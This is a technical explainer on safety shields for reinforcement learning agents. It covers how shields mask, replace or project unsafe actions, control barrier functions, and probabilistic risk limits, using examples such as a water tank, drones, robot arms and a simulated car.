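Intervening as late as possible also has a drawback. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that post-posed shields built for minimum interference can make a system oscillate at the edge of its safe states. Suppose a poor policy for the tank always requests "open", water flows in at 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and 1 litre per second flows out. The level climbs to 98, where the shield closes the valve. It then falls to 93, the first level at which the shield allows opening,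 and climbs again. The valve switches every five seconds for as long as the policy runs, without breaking any rule.

### Rewarding an action that never happened

Suppose that during training the agent chooses a¹, the post-posed shield replaces it with a, and the environment returns the reward r. The agent uses r to update its estimate for a, the action that produced it. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to update the estimate for a¹.

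One option is to give a¹ a negative reward. The agent then learns that the action is unsafe in that state without a violation occurring. However, this does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

The other option is to give a¹ the reward r as well. This is accurate while the shield is in place, because choosing a¹ then has exactly the same effect as choosing a. But the agent never has to learn which actions are unsafe, and an optimal policy may well include some. At 95 litres, for instance, "open" and "close" would have the same estimated value, and the policy could settle on "open". The shield would keep the valve closed, but the tank may overflow if the shield is removed.

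The shield must therefore stay on after training in both cases. A pre-emptive shield must stay on too, because the agent has never tried the blocked actions. Its estimates for them are only the starting values or, with a neural network, guesses extrapolated from other states.

Rankings can speed up learning here. If all k ranked actions are unsafe, the agent can update k + 1 estimates after one step, one for each ranked action and one for the executed action.

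### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms are proven to approach an optimal policy in any Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that this guarantee still holds when a shield overrules the agent, because the shield can be treated as part of the environment.

Let P(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let f(s) be what the shield observes in state s. The combined process has states (s, g), each made up of an environment state and a shield state. With a pre-emptive shield, its available actions in (s, g) are those in λ(g, f(s)). With a post-posed shield, all actions remain available, but each has the consequences of the action that replaces it:

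P′( (s, g), a, (s′, g′) ) = P( s, b, s′ ), where b = λ(g, f(s), a) and g′ = δ(g, f(s), b).

For any other g′ the probability is zero. The result is again a Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on every such process converges on this one.

The argument holds only if the shield's corrections stay fixed over time. If a shield replaced "north" with "east" early in training and with "west" later, the probabilities P′ would change, and the combined process would no longer be a Markov decision process. The shield can choose replacements at random, as long as their probabilities depend only on the environment state, the shield state and the agent's ranking. The argument does not cover a shield that is rebuilt during training, like the one Georgescu and colleagues repair when an assumption fails, at least until the rebuilding stops.

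The learner must also observe the shield's state. At 50 litres, the request "close" closes the valve if it has been open for three seconds, but has no effect if it has been open for only one. A learner that observes only the level would see the same action have different results at the same level. The tank would still be safe, because safety does not depend on what the learner observes, but the convergence proof would no longer apply.

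A shield needs no memory if its rule concerns single moments, such as "never touch a wall", and the current observation determines the state of the abstraction. Observing the environment is then enough.

The learner approaches the best policy that the shield allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy. In the example with the taps, the most economical policy might open the valve at 94 litres, and the shielded learner would never find it, however long it trained. The argument also doesn't help algorithms that lack a convergence proof even without a shield, which generally include deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate returns.

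### Grid worlds, a submarine and the tank

The first experiments use a simulated robot that moves north, south, east or west on a grid. On a 9 by 9 grid, it must visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall or staying on any of four bombs for more than two consecutive steps. On a second grid, 15 by 9, it must visit two regions while another robot circles the centre. The robot receives a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a safety rule. It learns by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state.

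Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the smaller world, which has more complicated rules, and 0.6 seconds for the larger one. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

In the 9 by 9 world, Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a large penalty in place of a shield. The robot trained this way did not reach the maximum reward, while a shielded robot and an unshielded robot with the ordinary penalty both did. The large penalty apparently made the robot too cautious to do its job well.

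An experiment in the 15 by 9 world compared four versions of the post-posed shield, with rankings of one or three actions and with or without punishment for replaced actions. Only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the optimal path. This fits the idea that a robot does better if it helps choose the replacement, but the paper does not state how many training runs each curve is based on, so the result is weak evidence for preferring one version over another.

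Both grid shields were built from an exact model of the world, so the experiments don't test how well shielding works when the abstraction is rough or wrong.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules: surface before the oxygen runs out, and do not surface with plenty of oxygen left and no divers on board. Shielding did not change the agent's learning performance, and the shielded agent broke neither rule. The agent had only the screen images, but the shield took the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers directly from the game's simulator.

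The tank's shield took less than a second to compute. The simulated heater's energy use had several local minima, so a learner could get stuck at a water level that was better than nearby levels but not the best overall. Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning and with a related method, SARSA. All of them found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so in significantly less time because the shield had ruled out part of what the others had to explore.

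### A car in a world of 480 by 480 pixels

In the driving experiment, an agent learns to drive clockwise around a block in a square world 480 pixels wide. At each step, the car moves 3 pixels forward and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees towards whichever of eight headings the agent chooses. The agent receives the car's two coordinates and the sine and cosine of its current heading, and a deep Q-network with three hidden layers estimates the value of choosing each heading. The agent receives a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each anticlockwise step. Hitting a wall brings a penalty and a restart.

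The only safety rule is not to crash into a wall. The shield receives as input which side of the car has a wall less than 60 pixels away. A rough calculation suggests that this is enough warning. At 7.5 degrees per step, a quarter turn takes 12 steps, and a car heading straight for a wall moves only about 23 pixels closer before it is driving parallel to it, which is less than half of the 60 pixels.

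Alshiekh and colleagues computed a pre-emptive and a post-posed shield for the car, each in 2 seconds. They compared both with an unshielded agent over about 150 episodes. The unshielded agent improved but was still crashing at the end. The agent with the post-posed shield, which was not punished when the shield replaced its actions, learned faster and never crashed.

The experiment shows that a shield can work alongside a neural network even if it is synthesized without using the network's inner workings. It is a very limited test of driving. The car moves at a constant speed and never needs to brake, so the shield doesn't have to compute a stopping distance. The toy world also has no lanes, speed limits or traffic lights, so the experiment doesn't test Alshiekh and colleagues' suggestion that shields could keep a car in the correct lane, below the speed limit and behind the line at a red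 light, while the learner handles comfort and the passenger's preferences.

More importantly, nothing in it moves except the car. The abstraction has to cover only the car's own motion, which the simulator's designers chose. On a road, it would also have to cover everything that pedestrians and other drivers might do, and a shield that guards against the worst case may have no safe action except standing still. The toy car's position is also known exactly, so the experiment leaves out perception errors.

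Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable, because whether an action is safe depends on the state of the environment, and something has to supply that information. Modeling a tank or a block with four walls takes little work, but modeling traffic took much longer. In 2025, Cano Córdoba still described the shields in *Towards Responsible AI* as the first for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators.

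## Masking, replacing or projecting actions: what each does to learning

A robot's motors, unlike the water tank's valve, accept any value within a range. An unsafe command can therefore have infinitely many safe substitutes, and which one the shield uses affects what the robot learns. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the published methods into masking, replacement and projection, and tests them against each other.

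### Three ways to change an action

All three methods need a function φ(s, a) that returns 1 if the shield can prove action a safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may return 0 for a safe action but must never return 1 for an unsafe one.

Masking is pre-emptive, because the agent can choose only actions for which φ is 1. If the agent chooses at random among a few actions, the mask sets the probability of the unsafe ones to zero and rescales the others. Suppose a drone would fly north with probability 0.5, east with 0.3 and south with 0.2. If north is unsafe, it flies east with probability 0.6 and south with 0.4.

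Replacement and projection are both post-posed. Replacement discards an unsafe action and executes a safe one, which need not resemble it. The substitute may be a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller, a simple controller that always has a safe response. Projection executes the safe action closest to the proposed one:

ã = argmin dist(a, â) over all â with φ(s, â) = 1.

Here a is the proposed action, â is a candidate substitute, and dist is a distance measure, such as the absolute difference between two numbers.

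Suppose a drone can tilt between −10 and 10 degrees, but only tilts between −4 and 4 are safe at the moment. Its failsafe controller levels the drone.

| Method | Agent proposes 3° | Agent proposes 7° |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, failsafe | 3° | 0° |
| Replacement, random | 3° | anything from −4° to 4° |
| Projection | 3° | 4° |
| Masking by rescaling | 1.2° | 2.8° |

The method in the last row squeezes the full range of actions into the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues proposed it because they found no masking method for continuous actions. In the example, it multiplies every tilt by 8/20, so it changes safe proposals too. It works only if both ranges have the same centre. With several action variables, the safe set must also be a box aligned with the axes, which can exclude many safe actions.

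The methods also differ in which actions the agent tries. If the drone proposes all tilts equally often early in training, projection executes exactly −4 degrees 30% of the time and exactly 4 degrees another 30%, so the agent gets most of its experience at the edges of the safe range. Random replacement and rescaling both spread the tilts evenly across that range.

Masking demands the most from the engineer because it needs the full set of safe actions in every state, while a failsafe replacement needs only one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that supports both masking and replacement. Its post-posed shield, which replaces unsafe actions after the agent has chosen them, lets the user choose the substitute. This can be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action to which the agent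 assigns the highest value.

### Control barrier functions

For the water tank, a backward search through 602 game states found the safe actions. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so they do not fit in a finite table unless the engineer rounds them. A control barrier function is a common alternative. It assigns each state a number h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its border and negative outside. The shield accepts an action only if

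dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. For h to qualify as a control barrier function, some action must satisfy the condition in every state.

Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly, and h is its distance from a wall in metres. With α equal to 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, at up to 0.5 metres per second from 0.5 metres away, and not at all once it is at the wall.

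For such a robot the condition is linear in the velocity, and the projection has a simple formula. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use it to avoid solving an optimization problem at every training step. Let v be the proposed velocity, g the gradient of h (the direction in which h rises fastest) and b = −αh. If g·v ≥ b, the shield leaves v alone. Otherwise it executes

v′ = v + (b − g·v) g / ‖g‖².

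Suppose the robot is half a metre from the wall and its proposed velocity is 2 metres per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second along it. Then g = (1, 0), b = −0.5 and v = (−2, 1), so v′ = (−0.5, 1). The shield slows the approach and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

Finding h is hard. Distance alone would not work for a car, which cannot change its speed instantly, so h would also have to account for stopping distance. Krasowski and colleagues note that finding a suitable function is especially difficult when obstacles move, and that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Another difficulty is that the condition holds in continuous time but the controller acts in steps, which introduces an error. Yang and colleagues prove that this error goes to zero as the steps get shorter, but for steps of a fixed length, their bound still allows h to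 fall slightly below zero.

### A pendulum and a flying robot

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent balances a pendulum upright. In the other, it keeps a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that can move only in a vertical plane hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The differences were clearer in the quadrotor task. All the shields for a task used the same safe set, computed so that every state in it has at least one action that keeps the system inside the set despite any disturbance within fixed limits.

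The agents trained with five common set-ups. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) had two versions, one with continuous actions and one with a short list of discrete ones. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC) used continuous actions, and a deep Q-network (DQN) used discrete ones. Each configuration ran ten times with different random seeds, and each also ran without a shield as a baseline.

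No shielded agent ever left the safe set, as expected from the proof. The simulated disturbances stayed within the limits assumed in the shield's design, so this result does not test the model. All the baselines broke the safety rule during training. In the quadrotor tests after training, unshielded continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC still had violation rates of 94% to 96%. They also hovered badly, with mean rewards between −0.86 and −0.90 (closer to zero is better), but unshielded discrete PPO had no violations and a reward of −0.11.

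The next table gives mean rewards for shielded quadrotors after training. The percentages are intervention rates, the share of steps in which the shield changed the action. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action.

| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
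| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.15 |

Masking has no comparable intervention rate because the agent never proposes an unsafe action. With SAC, replacement reached −0.15 and intervened in 5% of steps, while projection reached −0.20 and intervened in 52%.

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performs best on average, which holds for the quadrotor, but the ranking changes with the algorithm. Masking was the best method with TD3 and the worst with DQN. With continuous PPO, projection beat masking and random replacement, although its lead over random replacement was smaller than the standard deviation of its own results. Replacing unsafe actions with the failsafe controller's output did even better with continuous PPO, scoring −0.27, but with discrete PPO it scored only −0.34, far behind random replacement. An engineer choosing a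 method for a different robot should probably test more than one.

The experiments also compared ways of crediting the reward after a correction. The agents in the table above credited the reward to the action they had proposed. A second group did the same but also received a penalty for each unsafe proposal. A third group credited the executed action instead, and a fourth learned from both the penalized proposal and the executed action.

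PPO did badly when the executed action was credited, although this looks like the most accurate option. Discrete PPO with random replacement scored −0.42, and the shield still intervened in 82% of steps after training. With the penalty, the same agent scored −0.11 and needed almost no interventions. That difference is larger than any between the three methods in the table. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it assumes its training data come from its current policy, and a substituted action does not. SAC, TD3 and DQN are off-policy and can learn from actions that another controller chose. With SAC, all four options scored between −0.15 and −0.16.

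On average across all five set-ups, the penalty gave the highest rewards and the lowest intervention rates for both replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, but warn that its size may need careful tuning for other tasks.

### When the shield steps in too late

A late intervention can make a system oscillate, as in the water tank, and may also leave few good options. Krasowski and colleagues observed this loss of options with projection, which tends to put the system on the border of the safe set, where fewer safe actions remain for the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the agent had hardly any safe actions left. Small rounding errors could leave the optimization problem without a solution, so the shield needed a backup.

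In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Thumm, Pelat and Althoff studied a robot arm that works next to a person. Their agent chooses a movement that lasts several time steps. At every step, the shield checks that the arm could make one more step of the movement and then stop without hitting anything. A movement can pass the first check but fail a later one, which makes the arm brake abruptly partway through.

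The remedy is to check the whole movement, and the stop that follows it, before the arm starts moving. If the check fails, one version tries random movements until it finds one that passes. The other shortens the movement to a point that the arm can reach without a collision. If neither finds a usable movement, the arm executes a neutral action such as staying where it is. The original shield keeps running as well, so the guarantee does not depend on the extra check.

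In the simulated arm task, the original shield intervened in 2.5% of the agent's steps after training. Both versions of the remedy cut this to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not reduce performance, and the shortened movements reduced it only slightly. On Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks from OpenAI, the shortened movements again reduced interventions sharply. Random replacement helped less there because it often failed to find a movement that passed the shield's check.

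Thumm and colleagues also tried penalizing interventions on one of the navigation tasks. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent put avoiding the shield above all else and do its task badly. This qualifies the benchmark's favourable result for penalties. A constant penalty helped a hovering quadrotor, but it can easily make a robot too cautious when it has to pass close to moving obstacles.

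The second remedy is to look further ahead. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* applies it to Dyna-Q, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and practises on it between real moves. The shield checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, it copies the agent's value estimates for nearby states and updates the copy through simulated moves, correcting each unsafe move as it would a real one. The agent then takes the action that looks best in the updated copy, unless a final check blocks it as unsafe.

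In the experiments, a trained agent acts in a grid that differs from the one it learned on. In the first grid, new obstacles block the learned path. An ordinary shield that stops the agent as its fallback prevents crashes, but the agent then stands in front of the obstacle forever. With a prediction length of N = 0, the agent moves around but still gets trapped in a loop. The table shows the results for longer predictions, averaged over several starting positions.

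| Shield, first grid | Path length relative to the shortest | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stop as fallback | never arrives | – |
| Prediction, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.15 s |
| Prediction, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.76 s |

In the second grid, a gate stays closed until the third step. With the ordinary shield, the agent took the shortest path, because it stopped at the gate, which soon opened. With N = 1, paths were 5.8% longer than necessary. If the gate had stayed closed until step seven or later, walking around would have been better, but the ordinary shield would have kept the agent waiting.

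More than a second per step is far too slow for most machines, though the times come from research code. Moving obstacles are a bigger problem for using the method. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, a shield that must give a hard guarantee has to treat up to 25 cells as possibly occupied by the third prediction step, which is more than half of these small grids.

Both remedies depart from minimum interference by overriding some actions that an ordinary shield would allow, to reduce emergency stops or improve the chance of reaching the goal.

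### Taking the shield away after training

A policy that is safe without a shield is useful in practice. A walking robot, for example, has limited computing power on board, and its noisy estimate of its own position makes precise safety checks unreliable. An agent that has trained behind a shield for millions of steps may have learned to behave safely by itself.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that moves to a goal among obstacles. They trained it with a shield based on a control barrier function, with a penalty, with both, or with neither. The penalty had two parts, one for how far a proposed action violated the barrier condition and one for how far the shield had to change it. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision in 1,000 random test worlds.

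| Training | Tested with the shield | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the robot was trained with a shield but no penalty for unsafe proposals, it did worse after the shield was removed than if it had been trained without one. Like a water-tank agent trained without penalties, it had no reason to avoid proposing unsafe actions.

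Adding the penalty largely fixes this, but training with the penalty alone did almost as well. The difference of 0.8 percentage points over 1,000 worlds is too small to mean much. The shield's clearer benefit was preventing violations during training. With random disturbances added to the robot's motion, the combined method led by more, 91.7% to 87.6%.

Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation and ran it without a shield. It avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the barrier terms could not do. These demonstrations show that the robot succeeded on particular courses, but they give no failure rate for the hardware.

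Even in the simple simulation, removing the shield raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. More fundamentally, the mathematical result in *CBF-RL* applies to a controller that satisfies the barrier condition in every state. The shield enforces that condition on each action, but the penalty only discourages violations, and there is no proof that the trained network satisfies the condition in states it has not visited. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that the shield must stay at deployment, because the guarantee covers only the corrected action.

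Later results depend heavily on the test conditions. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), a policy trained with SAC collided in 98.3% of episodes after its shield was removed. To fix this, the paper used distillation, training the policy to imitate a shielded controller. The distilled policies had no collisions in their training setting of three agents and four obstacles, but with 16 agents they collided in 2% to 13% of episodes.

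Adding a shield only after training can also cause problems. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that a control barrier function often pushed a robot into positions its policy had not encountered in training and struggled to recover from. A shield that instead slowed the robot along its intended path achieved a 51% higher task success rate.

The safest arrangement is therefore to use the same shield during training and afterwards. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent that knows nothing about the shield can still approach, in the long run, the best performance the safety rule allows, as long as the shield is permissive enough and stays on. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), agents trained this way learned strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

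## Shields that tolerate a small risk: what they can and cannot guarantee

The shields described so far forbid any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In an uncertain environment, that may rule out nearly every action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tests such a shield, called a "classical shield", on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. One agent fell into the pit in 12.5% of runs without the shield and never fell with it, but the shield allowed only 2% of the agent's actions.

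In other cases every policy carries some risk. A drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically, and any sensor can fail. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a model is too optimistic if its sensors never fail and too pessimistic to be useful if they always do. The alternative is to give failures a probability and keep the total risk below a limit.

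### A limit relative to the safest action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield of this kind. For each action a in the current state, they compute val(a), the probability of ever reaching a bad state if the agent takes a and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows a if

δ · val(a) ≤ val(a*),

where a* is the safest action available and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.25 it allows up to four times the lowest available risk, so if the safest action carries a 1% risk, the agent may take actions with a risk of up to 4%.

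The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has an allowed action, even in a state where every action is dangerous. But because the limit is a ratio, it can be very loose or very strict. If the safest action carries a 20% risk, δ = 0.25 allows a risk of 80%. If the safest action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, for any δ above zero. In all of Heck and colleagues' test problems, some policy was completely safe from the start, and this δ-shield behaved like a classical one.

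The calculation requires probabilities for the other agents' moves. To estimate these, Jansen and colleagues observed the agents in small training arenas and counted how often each one made each move, given where the controlled agent was. They left out of the model everything that affects only the reward, which made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. In the arcade game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, shielded agents violated the safety rule less often than unshielded ones and also performed better.

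### Risk over a fixed number of steps

Jansen and colleagues' val(a) measures the risk of action a over the whole future, which is a problem for a machine that runs for a long time. If every step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.1%, the risk is 63% over 1,000 steps and 100% over an unlimited run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore calculates the risk over only the next h steps, where h might be the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

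Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is itself bad. Otherwise x(s, 0) = 0, and

x(s, h) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The program first computes x for h = 1 in every state, then uses those values for h = 2, and so on. The running time is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h. The shield allows an action if its sum is at most a limit ε.

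For the drone in cell 4A, which misses the buildings with probability p if it flies north and never if it flies east, the formula gives

x(4A, h) = min{ 1, (1 − p) + p · x(4B, h − 1) }.

If p is 0.95, the risk over one step is 5%. Over a longer horizon, it also includes 0.95 times the remaining risk from cell 4B. A classical shield treats 4A as lost, but with ε = 0.05 and a one-step horizon, the probabilistic shield lets the drone fly north.

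The article tests this method on a drone that the wind pushes off course with a probability of 5%, using a horizon of 20 steps. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly around a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly more distance from them than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned higher rewards with these two shields than with ε = 0 or no shield, although it had more accidents in training than with ε = 0.

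### Small risks that add up

Suppose the limit is 10% and a risky shortcut carries a 6% chance of collision. After the shortcut the drone could fly safely for the rest of the mission, so the lowest achievable risk after choosing it is 6%, and the shield allows it. If the drone survives and requests another shortcut, the shield computes 6% again and allows that too. The total risk after n shortcuts is 1 − 0.94ⁿ:

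| Shortcuts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 6% | 11.6% | 16.9% | 46.1% |

Each decision stays within the risk limit, but the mission's total risk exceeds it from the second shortcut on. The δ-shield has the same flaw. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) notes that Jansen and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the resulting policy, which may violate the limit in practice.

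*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges the problem but keeps the step-by-step check. A shield that remembered earlier risks would block actions because of dangers the drone had already survived, and such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to limit the danger from now on, but an operator who wants no more than one flight in ten to crash needs a limit on the total risk over a whole flight.

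One way to limit the total risk is to give each step its own share of it. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the shares add up to at most ε, and a backup policy can keep the risk within ε from the start, the shielded agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. For a limit of 10%, the shares could be 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. With these shares, the agent could never take a shortcut that carries a 6% risk, even though taking it once would stay within the limit.

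### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

A classical shield is both safe and maximally permissive, meaning it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can have both properties when the risk limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

Their proof uses a tiny example. A coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room with equal probability. In each room, the agent can act carefully, which is completely safe, or recklessly, which always leads to the bad state. The limit is 0.5. Three policies matter:

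| Policy | Left room | Right room | Probability of the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | reckless | careful | 0.5 |
| B | careful | reckless | 0.5 |
| C | reckless | reckless | 1 |

A and B are within the limit and C is not. Now suppose that some shield is both safe and maximally permissive.

1. The shield must never interfere with A, so it must allow the reckless action in the left room.
2. It must never interfere with B, so it must allow the reckless action in the right room.
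3. In the left room, C has done exactly what A would have done, so the shield must treat the two alike and let C act recklessly.
4. In the right room, it must let C act recklessly for the same reason, because C looks like B.
5. C therefore reaches the bad state with probability 1, and the shield is not safe.

The same argument works for other limits if we add a random first step. If the limit is 10%, for example, this step can lead straight to the bad state with probability 5%, to the coin toss with probability 10%, and otherwise to safety. The total risk is then at most 10% exactly when the risk after the coin toss is at most 50%.

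Giving the shield more memory would not help, because it observes only one run, while the limit applies across all possible runs. Those include what the agent would have done in the other room. This does not matter when the limit is zero, because a single run that can reach the bad state already violates it.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Every shield has to give something up, so Heck and colleagues define three kinds with different trade-offs. Two of them keep a running total of how the agent has behaved, but use different assumptions about the runs that did not happen.

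The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in all other runs. Let Vmin(s) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from s, and Qmin(s, d) the lowest probability once the agent has made choice d, which may be a random mixture of actions. The incurred risk is

Σ Pr(k) · ( Qmin(sₖ, dₖ) − Vmin(sₖ) ),

where the sum covers all choices so far, including the proposed one, and Pr(k) is the probability that the run reaches its k-th state by this path. The shield allows the choice if the sum is at most ν − Vmin(s₀), where ν is the limit and s₀ the initial state. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

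The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in all other runs. It uses the highest probabilities, Vmax and Qmax, and adds up how much safer the agent has been than the worst policy:

Σ Pr(k) · ( Vmax(sₖ) − Qmax(sₖ, dₖ) ).

It allows a choice beyond the safest ones only if this incurred safety is at least Vmax(s₀) − ν.

Heck and colleagues analyze a small example that could describe a robot crossing three icy patches, each with a 10% risk of falling. The robot can detour around each of the first two patches, but not the third. Its total risk can range from 10% to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, and the limit is 20%. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to cross the first patch or take the detour. This adds 4.5 percentage points to the lowest risk. The optimistic shield allows an increase of up to 10 points, so it permits the coin toss. The pessimistic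 shield requires the robot to be at least 7.1 points safer than under the worst policy. The coin toss makes it only 4.05 points safer, so this shield makes the robot take the detour. If the robot chooses the detour itself, it is 8.1 points safer than under the worst policy. The pessimistic shield then permits any choice at the second patch, because crossing both remaining patches gives a total risk of only 19%.

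The optimistic shield solves the drone's problem with repeated shortcuts, at least if the drone always requests one and surviving leads to a single next state. The incurred risk is 6% after the first shortcut and would be 11.6% after the second, so the shield blocks the second. The shield does not solve the two-room problem. A reckless action in either room adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the incurred risk, which is exactly what the limit permits, so the shield allows policy C.

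The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices in any single run could have come from a safe policy. The pessimistic shield always keeps the total risk within the limit, but it may block a safe policy for as long as an unsafe one could have made the same choices. In the two-room example, it never allows a reckless action. The δ-shield may allow a run that no safe policy could have produced, and it may block a safe policy even when no unsafe one could have made the same choices.

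A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. For the two rooms, one saturated shield allows reckless actions only on the left and another only on the right. A third kind splits the risk, allowing a reckless action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. None of these is more permissive than the others in every respect, so someone has to choose between them. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but give no general algorithm for computing one.

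They do give a method that gets closer to one over time. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's past choices. For each choice, it calculates the highest risk any policy could cause if the shield allowed that choice too, and adds the choice if that risk is within the limit. The order matters, because allowing recklessness on the left uses up the risk that could have been allowed on the right. An online version starts without a log and updates the shield after each episode. It must not update during an episode, because the shield would then allow recklessness in whichever room the agent happened to enter, and would let policy C through again.

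### Safety and permissiveness in tests

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the grid with the pit, a power-management task and two drone deliveries. The next table shows results for agents that pursue the reward and ignore safety, with a limit of 20%. In each shielded column, the first number is the probability of reaching a bad state within 50 steps, and the second is the share of actions the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield is a variant that limits the added risk instead of the ratio.

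| Problem | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | From a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with pit | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Smaller drone task | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Larger drone task | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

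The two constructed shields stayed within the limit in every row and allowed far more actions than the classical shield in most rows. The additive δ-shield had no effect in the second and third rows, where the agent was too dangerous. In the last row it happened to meet the limit and allowed more actions than the safe shields, so a heuristic can do better on a particular problem, but a designer would have to check each case to know whether it does.

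The constructed shields did less well with agents that chose actions at random. On the smaller drone task, they allowed about 72% of a random agent's actions, the same as the classical shield. The constructed shields learn from the agent's past choices, and a random agent rarely repeats a long sequence of choices.

The pessimistic shield was of little practical use, since it allowed almost exactly the same actions as the classical one. The optimistic shield failed badly with random agents. On the grid with the pit, the agent reached the pit in about 73% of runs whether the limit was 5%, 10% or 20%. This may be because the formula for the incurred risk multiplies each risk by the probability of the exact run so far, which shrinks quickly for a random agent.

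Memory also affects how many actions a shield allows. A version that decides from the current state alone allowed 16% of actions on the larger drone task, as few as the classical shield. On the power-management task it allowed 92%, slightly more than the shield with full memory.

Running times were modest. Counting simulation time, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 decisions per second on one processor core, and the online shield handled 700 to 1,800. The online shield is slower on longer episodes, handling about 300 decisions per second on 200-step episodes of the smaller drone task. It also used up to 432 megabytes of memory, compared with about 10 or less for the classical shield. The largest test problem had 87,000 states.

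### Asking the agent to divide up its risk

The impossibility proof depends on the shield not knowing what the agent would do in the other room. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make the agent declare this in advance. Each state comes with a budget q, the highest probability of a violation still allowed from there on. With every action a, the agent also assigns a budget q′(s′) to each possible next state s′. The shield accepts the combination if

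Σ P(s, a, s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q,

and if no q′(s′) is below the lowest risk achievable from s′. (In practice, the shield uses a close upper bound on that lowest risk.)

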